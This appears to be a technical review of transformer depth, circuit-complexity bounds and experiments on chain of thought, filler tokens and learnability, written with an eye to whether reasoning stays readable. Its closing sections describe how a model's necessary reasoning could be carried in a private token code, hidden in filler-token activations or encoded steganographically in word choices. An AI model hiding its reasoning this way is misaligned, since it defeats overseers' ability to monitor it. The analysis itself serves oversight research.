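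These figures cover only depth. The construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens after the input, one for each combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$. For 128 points, that is more than two million tokens. A context window of 256,000 tokens fits at most 63 points, for which the construction needs only 30 layers. In practice, the amount of parallel work would therefore limit the construction before depth does.

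Depth is much more efficient than width for these problems. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise the hard regular languages at all lengths only if its width grows faster than any power of $n$ or, as the earlier results on short chains imply, its chain grows faster than $\log n$. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compared depth and chain length in trained networks on a word problem with 64 elements. A network that repeated its layers had 0.8% accuracy after four repetitions and 100% after six ($\log_2 64$). A network with a chain had 0.8% accuracy with 16 steps and 100% with 32.

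Logarithmic depth doesn't help with everything. Evaluating a circuit given in the input and checking a set of if-then rules for contradictions are P-complete, meaning that every problem in P reduces to them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers can't solve such problems with depth $\log n$, or any fixed power of $\log n$, unless every problem in P has a similarly shallow circuit, which few researchers believe.

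### How far trained networks get on A5

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists from A5, of various lengths up to 1,024. The network had to give the running product at every position in a single pass. For each depth, they recorded the furthest position at which the best network was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8,$$

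where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the length, with $r^2 = 0.93$. Every 4.8 additional layers doubled the length. They also varied the width of six-layer networks between 128 and 1,024 and found that doubling the width added only about seven elements. According to the two fits, 24 layers at width 512 reach about 310 elements, and a six-layer network would need vectors with roughly $2^{49}$ entries to get as far.

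He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shallower networks, also of width 512, on lists of up to 128 elements. They measured the longest prefix over which a network was at least 90% accurate at every position. This prefix was about 8 elements long with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The first two values stayed the same when the lists got longer, as expected if depth sets the limit. The third is close to the maximum length of 128, so eight layers might be able to handle longer prefixes. Accuracy on the final product fell to chance at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, but was still 88.6% at 64 with eight.

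In both experiments, more layers allow longer lists, but the numbers differ. For eight layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives 31 elements, compared with 110 for He and colleagues. A likely reason is that He and colleagues trained each network on a single length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn to track states fairly efficiently at one fixed length but need much more data to cover several. The different accuracy thresholds probably explain little of the gap. An ordinary transformer did far worse in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), learning S5 only up to six elements and performing at chance from twelve on, even with eight times the standard training budget. All these measurements are only lower bounds on the length that a given depth permits.

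### Models with 60 to 120 layers

Many large language models have between 60 and 120 layers. There are at least three ways to estimate how many elements of A5 such a network might track in one pass. One is to use the length that the construction guarantees, and two others are to extrapolate from each set of measurements. The three values from He and colleagues closely fit a power law in which the length grows roughly as $d^{1.9}$.

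| Layers | Guaranteed by the construction | Merrill and Sabharwal's line | Power law through He and colleagues' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 31 | 110 |
| 24 | 16 | 310 | 880 |
| 60 | 8,192 | 57,000 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 1 million | 8,600 |
| 120 | 268 million | 330 million | 18,000 |

The two extrapolations differ by a factor of more than 10,000 at 120 layers, and both go far beyond the depths measured in these experiments. The construction is clearly not the best possible for shallow networks, since trained networks with 24 layers tracked hundreds of elements where it guarantees 16. This may be partly because a layer with several attention heads can fetch and combine more than two elements at a time. Even the lowest estimate for 60 layers is in the thousands, so limited depth alone is a poor reason to expect that a 60-layer model must write out its steps to follow a few hundred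 swaps.

An existing language model may still be unable to follow a few hundred swaps without writing out intermediate steps. The networks in these experiments were trained only on this task. They received one token per element, had the whole multiplication table in their weights, and were given the correct running product as a target at every position during training. A language model has to use some of its layers to recognise the task and read the rules from the prompt, and little of its training text would reward learning the pairwise method.

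Models can fall far short of what their depth allows. He et al. gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lists of elements from A5, described in words as rotations of an object. The prompt listed the result of each rotation from every orientation. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% at any length, even with only four rotations, although the largest model has 64 layers and composing four elements takes just two rounds. The models did equally badly on Z60, where adding up the moves would have been enough. These models needed a chain of thought, but the circuit bound doesn't explain why.

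### Tasks with a long serial core

Pairwise composition works when the combined effect of many steps can be described about as briefly as the effect of one. Any sequence of swaps among five items, however long, amounts to one of 120 rearrangements. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about state tracking in general, saying that a model can skip ahead if a series of updates collapses into one simpler update. The number of possible states matters less than the form of the updates. A Rubik's Cube has about $4 \times 10^{19}$ positions, but a list of 48 numbers can describe the effect of any sequence of turns, because the turns only rearrange 48 stickers.

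For other procedures, the description gets longer with each step. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) discusses Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's value in the next row depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, according to a table of eight cases. Predicting a cell many rows later is P-complete. A cell ten rows later depends on 21 cells, so a table with $2^{21}$ entries, about two million, can jump ten rows at once. A jump of twenty rows takes $2^{41}$ entries, about two trillion. The smaller table would reduce 1,000 rows to 100 rounds of lookups, but no one knows a method that would reduce them to ten rounds.

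The same distinction applies to computer programs. A loop that updates three single-digit variables has 1,000 possible states, so a table with 1,000 rows can describe the effect of any number of iterations, and composing such tables in pairs is a workable shortcut. With three 32-bit variables, a table would need $2^{96}$ rows. Shortcuts then exist only if the updates have a helpful form, such as adding a constant each time. SHA-1, the scrambling function in the forum argument, passes 160 bits from each step to the next, and its designers chose updates that don't have a helpful form.

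| Task | Steps in the usual procedure | What describes a block of steps | Rounds with known methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair among 1,000 statements for contradictions | about 500,000 comparisons, none of which depends on another | not needed | a few |
| Following 1,000 swaps of five cups | 1,000 | one of 120 rearrangements | 10 |
| Finding a path of up to 1,000 links | up to 1,000 | which pairs of points have a path between them | 10 |
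| Running Rule 110 for 1,000 rows | 1,000 | a table that grows exponentially with the block | about 100, with two million entries |
| Applying SHA-1 500 times | 40,000 | nothing short | about 40,000 |

A 100-layer model is too shallow for the last task. Rule 110 is borderline, because whether 100 layers are enough depends on how large a table fits into each layer. The model has enough depth for the first three tasks, but it may lack the width or may never have learned the method.

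*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proposes that many important problems belong in the same category as Rule 110, including the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering. It reserves "inherently serial" for problems that remain hard even if depth can grow as any fixed power of $\log n$, which is a stricter definition than He and colleagues use. Under it, the five cups are a parallel problem. The paper's argument for physics is that colliding billiard balls can simulate any computer. But typical questions about billiard balls don't involve simulating a computer, and the paper acknowledges that parallel methods may solve most instances that occur in practice, or give good enough approximations. It opens with the example of a hard Sudoku, in which each blank depends on others, and says that no algorithm can shortcut such a puzzle. But an ordinary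 Sudoku has a fixed size, and complexity theory gives no lower bound for a single size.

Planning includes both kinds of problem. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that planning is P-complete when actions have uncertain outcomes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning has fast parallel algorithms when outcomes are certain. Finding a route through a known road network is the easier kind, since two shortest routes combine into a longer one. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner has to choose the best action for every situation that might arise. The choices at one stage depend on the exact values at the next, and nobody knows how to compress many stages into one. A plan with only ten stages needs little depth in either case.

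*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) lists practical tasks that require a model to keep an exact state through a long sequence of operations, such as tracing a program's variables, following entities through a long document and planning database queries that join many tables. These are the ordinary tasks most likely to have long serial cores, though some will have short descriptions of the kind pairwise composition needs. By contrast, Guo and colleagues note that most school-style arithmetic problems take relatively few sequential steps. Summarising a report, finding the one relevant clause in a contract and checking claims against a source involve a lot of reading and comparison, but most of the comparisons don't depend on each other. A model with dozens of layers is unlikely to run out of depth on such tasks.

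## Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

A model can have enough depth for a task and still need a chain of thought, because training does not always find a solution that exists. The standard examples are parity and multiplication, which are both in TC0. As Amiri and colleagues point out, transformers struggle with them on longer inputs unless they write intermediate steps. Transformers do much better at addition, which is also in TC0, so membership in TC0 alone does not show whether a trained model needs a chain.

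Expressivity theorems address whether some setting of the weights computes a function. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on some examples. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that a network is large enough to compute parity but that the error, as a function of the weights, is too rugged for training to find weights that do so.

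### Why parity is hard to learn in one pass

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to how many input bits matter at once. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function $f$ on $n$ bits is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. It is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For parity it is $n$, since every flip changes the answer. For majority a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied, and the average grows like $\sqrt{n}$. With 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority about 8.

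As Hahn showed earlier, one flipped bit has only a tiny effect on soft attention, so a network that computes parity has to magnify it, for example through layer normalization. Hahn and Rofin prove that as inputs get longer, either the weights or this magnification must grow. The magnification also applies to small errors in the weights. Let $T_\theta$ be a transformer with weights $\theta$ and outputs of $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\Delta$ be a random change to the weights, of size $\rho$. If the vectors are wide enough compared with the number of layers, then

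$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} - \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is a random $n$-bit input and $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with the width of the vectors. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. However small the change to the weights, it ruins the network's answers on long enough inputs. For majority the bound is zero or less, so it predicts no such problem.

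The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which training can easily miss. The theorem also explains why networks that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones, since weights that are very slightly off can work well enough on 20-bit strings but fail on 2,000-bit strings.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with length. For majority and two even less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the effect rose sharply just as the error fell to zero, so training can find parity at that length. The theorem applies only to encoders in the limit of long inputs, and it describes the shape of the error function but not the path that training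 takes through it.

With a chain of thought, the network computes the running parity $t_i = x_i \oplus t_{i-1}$ at step $i$, where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. Each step depends on only two bits regardless of the string's length, so the bound no longer predicts a sharp minimum of the loss. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these running parities, its fragility stayed low even at around 300 bits.

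Written steps help in another way when the network must also discover which bits count. Kim and Suzuki studied this problem in 2024, and Amiri and colleagues distinguish it from computing the parity of the whole input. Suppose the answer is the parity of 16 unknown bits out of 32. There are about 601 million possible sets of 16, and a guess that gets even one bit wrong predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so accuracy doesn't improve as guesses get closer to the right set. If the training data also give the parities of pairs of the relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, each of the first targets depends on only two bits, and there are only 496 possible pairs.

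### Targets at every position

Experiments by He and colleagues show how much of a chain's benefit can come from the extra information it supplies during training. A network trained only on the final answer to compute parity in one pass reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and did no better than chance on longer inputs. When the training targets included the correct running parity at every position, the network still answered in one pass but reached at least 99.7% accuracy in 15 of 18 runs. The extra targets probably help because parity is easy to learn at the first few positions, and the network can use those results to learn the later ones. These networks needed the intermediate results to learn parity, but once trained they could compute it without writing out any steps.

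The same thing happened with the product of a list of permutations from S5, whose parity (odd or even) can be found by counting. With targets at every position, 19 of 24 networks learned to predict parity on lists of 32 to 128 elements. A network trained on shorter and medium-length lists to predict only the parity of the final product did no better than chance.

The clearest gap between what exists and what training finds is in the group A4 × Z5. An element of this group combines an even rearrangement of four cups with a move on a dial with five marks. A short parallel method for the product needs two rounds of counting:

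1. Four cups can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and every even rearrangement either keeps these three pairings in place or rotates them. Counting the rotations modulo 3 and the dial moves modulo 5 leaves four candidates out of 60.
2. The four remaining candidates differ by swaps of two pairs of cups at once. The network can use the rotation reached before each position to work out what that position contributes, and then compute two parities.

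He et al.'s four-layer networks learned the first round but never the second, even with targets at every position. In six runs on lists of 64 and 128 elements, they picked the right set of four candidates at least 99.9% of the time and then guessed among the four, so they were right only a quarter of the time. He et al. conclude that training does not find the rest of the circuit. They don't prove that a network of exactly this size could implement it, though two rounds of counting and a few lookups should not take many layers.

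The highest achievable accuracy for this group is 1, although a steady accuracy of 1/4 could easily be mistaken for the limit. The scores of about 1/60 on A5 and S5 could likewise have come from a failure of training. The evidence that those two groups are hard for every shallow circuit comes from theory, and the experiments add little to it.

The Qwen3 models could only guess without a chain of thought, and even with one they don't seem to use the shortcuts for Z60 and A4 × Z5. With a chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of four-element problems on A5, 60% on Z60 and 65% on A4 × Z5. It apparently works through all three groups the same way, one element at a time.

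### Shortcuts that hold only on familiar inputs

Liu and colleagues proved that finite-state machines have shallow shortcuts, and they also trained transformers to simulate a variety of these machines. Ordinary training found shortcuts that were accurate on new inputs from the training distribution, but accuracy dropped when the inputs were longer or had a different mix of symbols.

Parity shows how this can happen. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes a shortcut in which attention only has to supply the count of ones, because the feed-forward network has memorised which numbers are odd and which are even. If the training data are random 100-bit strings, the count lies between 35 and 65 in about 99.8% of them, so a network that has memorised those 31 cases will be almost perfect on a test set of the same kind.

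If each bit is instead a one with probability 0.8, the count is around 80 and almost never falls in the memorised range. The count also almost never falls in that range for random strings of 200 bits, which have about 100 ones. Training did not push the network to learn the right answers for such counts, whereas a correct step-by-step procedure would work on all of them. A benchmark that resembles the training data can't distinguish memorised answers from a correct procedure. High accuracy without a chain of thought is therefore good evidence that the model can do without one on inputs like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence about longer or unusual inputs.

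### Moving written steps inside the network

Training can also remove the need for a chain. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with a GPT-2 Small model (117 million parameters, 12 layers) that multiplied by writing out the partial products. They then repeatedly deleted the first few tokens of the chain from the training examples and trained the model further, until only the question and the answer remained. The table gives the share of products the model got entirely right.

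| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full chain | Writes the chain | Trained on answers only | Chain gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 74 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 148 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 246 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The models in the last two columns both answer without writing any steps. On nine-digit numbers, one is nearly always right and the other never is, entirely because they were trained differently. On 11-digit numbers, the method could not remove all the steps, but a model that wrote only some of them was still more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

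The procedure is delicate. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the training data, and when they removed 16, training on seven-digit numbers collapsed. Deleting from the end of the chain worked much worse than from the beginning. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed.

Gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Mistral 7B solved 38% after training on answers only, 51% after training that gradually removed the written chain, and 68% with the full chain. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%, so gradual removal lost nearly all of the chain's benefit.

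Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, repeated the four-digit experiment with a much smaller network and examined its internal workings. The two teams share two members, so this is not a fully independent replication. A two-layer network, trained from random weights, reached 100% accuracy when the chain was removed gradually during training. Trained on answers only, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the full products. A 12-layer network trained the same way did no better, so the failure was not due to a lack of depth.

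The trouble was in the middle digits. Number the digits of the two factors from the right as $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ and $b_0, b_1, \ldots$. Digit $k$ of the product is the last digit of

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. For 8331 × 5015, the column for $k=3$ is

$$1\cdot 5 + 3\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 1 + 8\cdot 5 + 1 = 49,$$

so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. This digit depends on all eight digits of the two factors. Under answer-only training, the network quickly learned the two digits at the right end of the product and the one at the left end, then a third from the right, and never the other four.

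The successful network used its first layer to multiply pairs of digits and store the results at various positions in the text, and its second layer to collect the products for each column. Bai and colleagues then taught the two-layer network to multiply without any chain. They kept the answer-only data but added a second training target, which required a linear readout from the second layer to predict the value of $\hat c_k$ at each digit of the answer. With this target, the network reached 99% accuracy.

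Answer-only training can also succeed with a different model or different data. Deng and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that multiplied four-digit numbers with 95% accuracy and five-digit numbers with 90%, and a version of GPT-2 Small that learned products of up to 14 digits from a mixture of short and long problems. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to writing the digits in a single row. If the digit products lie on a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeating a local operation.

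All of this is consistent with the circuit bounds, but it matters for oversight. If a model needs a chain only because of how it learned a task, a developer who trains it on ever shorter chains, perhaps to save money, could remove that need without making the model larger. Deng and colleagues list the loss of readable intermediate steps as a limitation of their method.

### Whether learned chains extend to longer problems

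A model also has to learn the procedure for writing the chain. The constructions used to prove that chains add expressive power show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A model trained on chains of 30 steps may not continue correctly to 60, and two recent theoretical results seem to conflict on when it will.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track the elements of a group by writing one step at a time. This includes problems as hard as anything in NC1, such as the five cups. In the paper's format, every state has its own name. A cup puzzle would read "b is a after swapping 1 and 2; c is b after swapping 2 and 3", and the chain would give the values of b and c in turn. To write the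 next line, the network finds the statement that mentions the name whose value it has just written.

How far the learned chain extends depends on what the network tracks. If the state is the whole row of cups, exactly one rearrangement leads from any given row to any other. Attention then concentrates on the right statement, and a network trained on short problems can handle length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the greatest length the setting allows and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $d$ were 10,000 and $c$ were 1/2, that would be 100 steps. If the state is the position of a single cup, many rearrangements have the same effect on it. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements take the cup from position 2 to position 3. This overlap spreads attention over irrelevant statements, and the chain extends only to a constant multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues prove that the network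 can then go further by training on its own chains, with each round doubling the length it can handle until it reaches $d$.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove a negative result about extending to longer inputs for models with a fixed vocabulary. They assume an idealised learner that selects the simplest network of a certain kind that fits every example up to the training length. Networks of this kind can count tokens and look at nearby positions, but they can't pick out an arbitrary distant position by its number. If such a network writes a chain of reasoning tokens to answer a yes-or-no question, the question is in TC0, however long the chain is. The guarantee that the learned network will work on longer inputs therefore doesn't hold for problems outside TC0.

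The earlier construction for the cups finds each swap by its position. It works at every length because its numbers become more precise as the input grows. The idealised learner is limited to networks of fixed precision, so it cannot find this solution.

Kraus and colleagues also prove that the same kind of learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that each position gets a unique label, which they call a signpost. The chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. The chain records each change to a memory cell as an old value and a new one. If a cell changes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to 1 again, the chain contains one more change to 1 than away from it, so the cell now holds 1. The network can determine this by counting the changes, without finding the latest one.

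| | Huang and colleagues | Kraus and colleagues, fixed vocabulary | Kraus and colleagues, growing vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique labels | a name for every state | only a fixed number | a signpost for every position |
| Learner | gradient descent, one layer | idealised | idealised |
| Problems | tracking group elements | yes-or-no questions | anything a Turing machine can compute |
| Extension to longer inputs | limited, but self-training increases it | guaranteed only for some problems in TC0 | guaranteed |

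The results are compatible because, as Kraus and colleagues note, Huang and colleagues' proof also needs a vocabulary that grows with the number of steps. In both positive results, the network can find its place by recognizing distinct tokens, while the negative result applies when it has to use position instead.

Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas by training six-layer transformers on problems of up to 30 elements and evaluating them on problems of up to 60. An ordinary chain for parity failed on the longer inputs. A better chain alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more token than the input has ones, so for 1101 it reads even, odd, even, odd. The model only has to compare two counts to write this chain, which worked at twice the training length. On S5, chains with signposts worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and did better still when they also recorded changes.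 These figures come from the best three runs in each condition, so a typical run may do worse.

Numbered steps helped existing language models too. Kraus and colleagues gave three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, five worked examples and then new problems of 10 to 30 elements. The models generally did better on S5 and on logical formulas when the examples had numbered steps, especially on the longer problems.

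A real model has a fixed context window, so it needs only finitely many labels. Kraus and colleagues calculate that half as many labels as the window has tokens would be enough, or 128,000 labels for a 256,000-token window. They leave open how ordinary training could reliably produce chains that extend this far. Until training can do so, a model may write a long enough chain for the task and still make mistakes when it has to find its place in a long input.

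## What necessary tokens must contain

Step 5 of the argument for written reasoning is the inference that if a model needs generated tokens, those tokens express its reasoning. This doesn't follow if the tokens help only by allowing the network more computation, or if they carry intermediate results in a form that nobody can read.

### Tokens that carry no information

Filler tokens, also called pause tokens or padding tokens, have content that is fixed in advance, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. They add computation because each dot has its own vector in every layer. For example, a dot can attend to two parts of the question and combine them in layer 5, and the answer position can attend to that dot in layer 6.

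Filler tokens don't add serial steps. With 1,000 dots instead of a written chain, the longest path through an 80-layer model is still 80 layers. The first dot's result in layer 80 could reach layer 1 again only by affecting the next token, but the next token is always a dot. In circuit terms, the size grows but the depth stays at 2,323. With $n^3$ dots the size is still polynomial in $n$, so one pass stays in TC0.

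A model that writes its own dots and decides when to stop conveys information through the number of dots, but a chain of at most $T$ dots has only $T+1$ possible contents. A circuit can test all of them in parallel, as in Li and colleagues' argument about very short chains, so this model also stays in TC0.

### What padding adds in theory

Filler tokens can extend what transformers compute to all of TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens compute exactly the functions in uniform TC0, assuming average-hard attention and log precision. Their proof uses logical formulas with phrases like "for some position $i$" or "for most pairs of positions $i$ and $j$", which can express every problem in TC0. For a formula with $k$ variables and an input of length $n$, the transformer gets $n^k$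 padding tokens, one for each way to assign input positions to the variables. Each token evaluates the formula for its own assignment, from the innermost part outwards. To check whether some position $i$ makes a part true, a token attends to the $n$ tokens whose assignments differ only in $i$ and averages their values.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use the extra tokens as the gates and wires of a circuit. One transformer layer copies gate values onto the wires, and the next computes the gates they lead to. With constant precision and vectors whose width grows as $\log n$, polynomially many pause tokens give all of AC0. Without them, a transformer computes only part of AC0, because it corresponds to a circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of $n$, and some functions in AC0 need larger circuits. (This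 separation allows a different network for each input length.)

With log precision, pause tokens let transformers compute everything in TC0, but London and Kanade can't prove that transformers without them compute less, again because the known lower bounds for TC0 are too weak. For constant precision, they prove that pause tokens can't replace layers. For any number of layers, transformers with some larger number can compute more, even if both get polynomially many pause tokens.

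### Training small networks to use filler

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on the 3SUM task. Given a list of short tuples of digits, the network must decide whether any three of them add to zero in every place, modulo 10. For example, 15, 62 and 33 do, since 1 + 6 + 3 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. Filler tokens suit this task because the network can use each dot to add one pair of inputs in one layer and look for a matching third input in the next.

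On lists of 12 three-digit tuples, the network was 100% accurate with filler and 66% accurate without it, which is close to guessing, even though the network without filler had trained for five times as many passes through the data. In a second task, the network counted pairs that added up to zero, but the inputs were scrambled in a way that only the last token specified. Accuracy was 78.7% with no extra tokens, 93.6% with filler that repeated the input, and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

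These gains needed special training. Half of the training examples contained a chain that listed the sum of every pair, which showed the network a parallel method. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than with an immediate answer. Training on chains whose later steps depended on earlier results also failed in eight of nine runs, and the ninth network hardly used its filler. Human-written reasoning mostly has this dependent form, so it is poor material for training a network to use filler.

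London and Kanade also found that two-layer transformers needed guidance to learn parity. Networks trained only on the final answer did not beat chance at any length, so they added intermediate targets. They trained a network with pause tokens to predict at the $j$-th pause token whether the input had at least $j$ ones, and a network without pause tokens to predict the running parity at each input position. The network without pause tokens fell to chance accuracy by 100 bits, while the one with them did much better on long inputs. Letting every position attend to the whole input also gave nearly perfect accuracy up to about 200 bits, so pause tokens help partly because they come after the entire input. The two-layer limit also matters, since He and colleagues' four-layer networks usually learned parity from running targets with no extra tokens.

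### Filler in large language models

Pfau and colleagues cite early experiments in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a benefit in a newer model: filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without a chain of thought.

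*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains in open-weight models that had no special training with filler. One task has the form "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well in these tests, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help.

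Although this task has several dependent steps, the gain is consistent with the claim that filler adds no depth. DeepSeek V3 evidently had enough layers for these few steps without filler, and the dots evidently let it use them more reliably. Brauer and colleagues applied the model's output step to the vectors in earlier layers to see what token each would produce. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in earlier layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

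The dots also affect the answer. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored vectors at 100 dots with those from another question, that question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens. Their automated method recovered the intermediate values from the hidden vectors in 82% to 94% of cases. A developer with access to these vectors can therefore sometimes read a computation that does not appear in the text, at least on tasks with clear intermediate values.

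The benefit of filler varies widely between models and tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three synthetic tasks. Every type of filler helped it count variables, and none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, but lists of animals or colours lowered it almost to zero. He et al. replaced Qwen3-32B's chain of thought with filler on a task that only requires counting marked items in a text. Its accuracy on the longest texts fell from 97% to 17%, although a TC0 circuit can count.

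| Task | Can filler help a network with a fixed number of layers? |
|---|---|
| 3SUM | yes, because dots can check all pairs at once |
| Parity | not with constant precision; with log precision it helped two-layer networks learn |
| Arithmetic with a few dependent steps | yes in some large models, because the steps fit into the layers |
| Following five cups through any number of swaps | it can't make this possible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
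| Applying SHA-1 500 times | no known way, since each of 40,000 rounds needs the result of the last |

### What the theorems require of a chain

On the tasks that filler can't rescue, the chain has to carry information. He and colleagues' theorem about erased chains establishes this for tasks with a low ceiling, and a companion theorem limits how easily anything else could have written the chain. Suppose a shallow circuit sees only the question and tries to produce the same chains as the model. Let $\eta$ be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, where 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they never overlap. Then

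$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta.$$

If the circuit's chains were nearly the same as the model's, the model would do nearly as well with them as with its own, and the whole procedure would be shallow. For long random lists from A5, a perfect model's accuracy is 1 and the ceiling is about 1/60, so $\eta$ must be at least about 59/60. Some tokens must therefore build on earlier ones through a number of rounds that grows with the input.

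This requirement applies only to part of the chain. He and colleagues also prove that any text a shallow circuit could derive from the question and the rest of the chain can be left out of the comparison. A few tokens may therefore do all the serial computation in a chain that also contains pages of fluent explanation.

Trained networks may also need to write more steps than the theory requires. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer networks were trained on A5 to write at most every second running product, and none did better than guessing.

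### The cups in a private code

In the example with four swaps, the chain was BACDE, BCADE, BCEDA, CBEDA. If we give each of the 120 arrangements an arbitrary name, the same chain becomes, say, K7, Q2, M9, D4. The network's table of 1,200 entries had a rule that swapping the cups in positions 3 and 5 turns BCADE into BCEDA. The rule is now that the same swap turns Q2 into M9. At the end, another table turns D4 back into CBEDA.

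The construction is otherwise identical, with the same number of tokens and the same accuracy. Erasing the coded chain would do just as much damage as erasing the original. The proof that a chain is enough requires only that different arrangements have different names, so it does not depend on what BCADE means. But a reader who sees only K7, Q2, M9, D4 learns nothing about the cups.

A reader could break this code by working through the swaps and matching the results to the names, but only if they knew what the model was computing. A network could also use a different code for each prompt. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a real system similar to this one, which learns to reason in abstract tokens that are not words in any human language.

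Ordinary prose can also contain a hidden code. A model's choice between "big" and "large" can carry one bit, so seven such choices can encode an arrangement of the cups, even in a text about gardening. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* cites work showing that transformers can, in principle, hide computation in text so that no observer can detect it, and predicts that training a model specifically to do this would eventually work.

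### An answer that a circuit can read

He and colleagues' locality theorem may sound as though it guarantees readable chains. For a question $x$ and the chain $c$ that the model wrote for it,

$$P(\text{the model is correct}) \le \max_D P\big(D(x,c) \text{ is correct}\big),$$

where $D$ ranges over all shallow circuits up to a certain depth and size, which depend only on the model. In other words, some shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as reliably as the model does. The proof takes one step: after the chain ends, the model produces its answer in a single pass, and that pass is itself such a circuit.

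This circuit can have the model's private code built in. For the coded cups, it looks up D4 in a 120-row table that a human reader doesn't have. The theorem also concerns only the answer, which the model is about to print anyway, not whether a reader can work out from the chain why the model chose it. If a task has a ceiling of 1, the theorem places no real constraint on the chain, since a shallow circuit can get the answer from the question alone.

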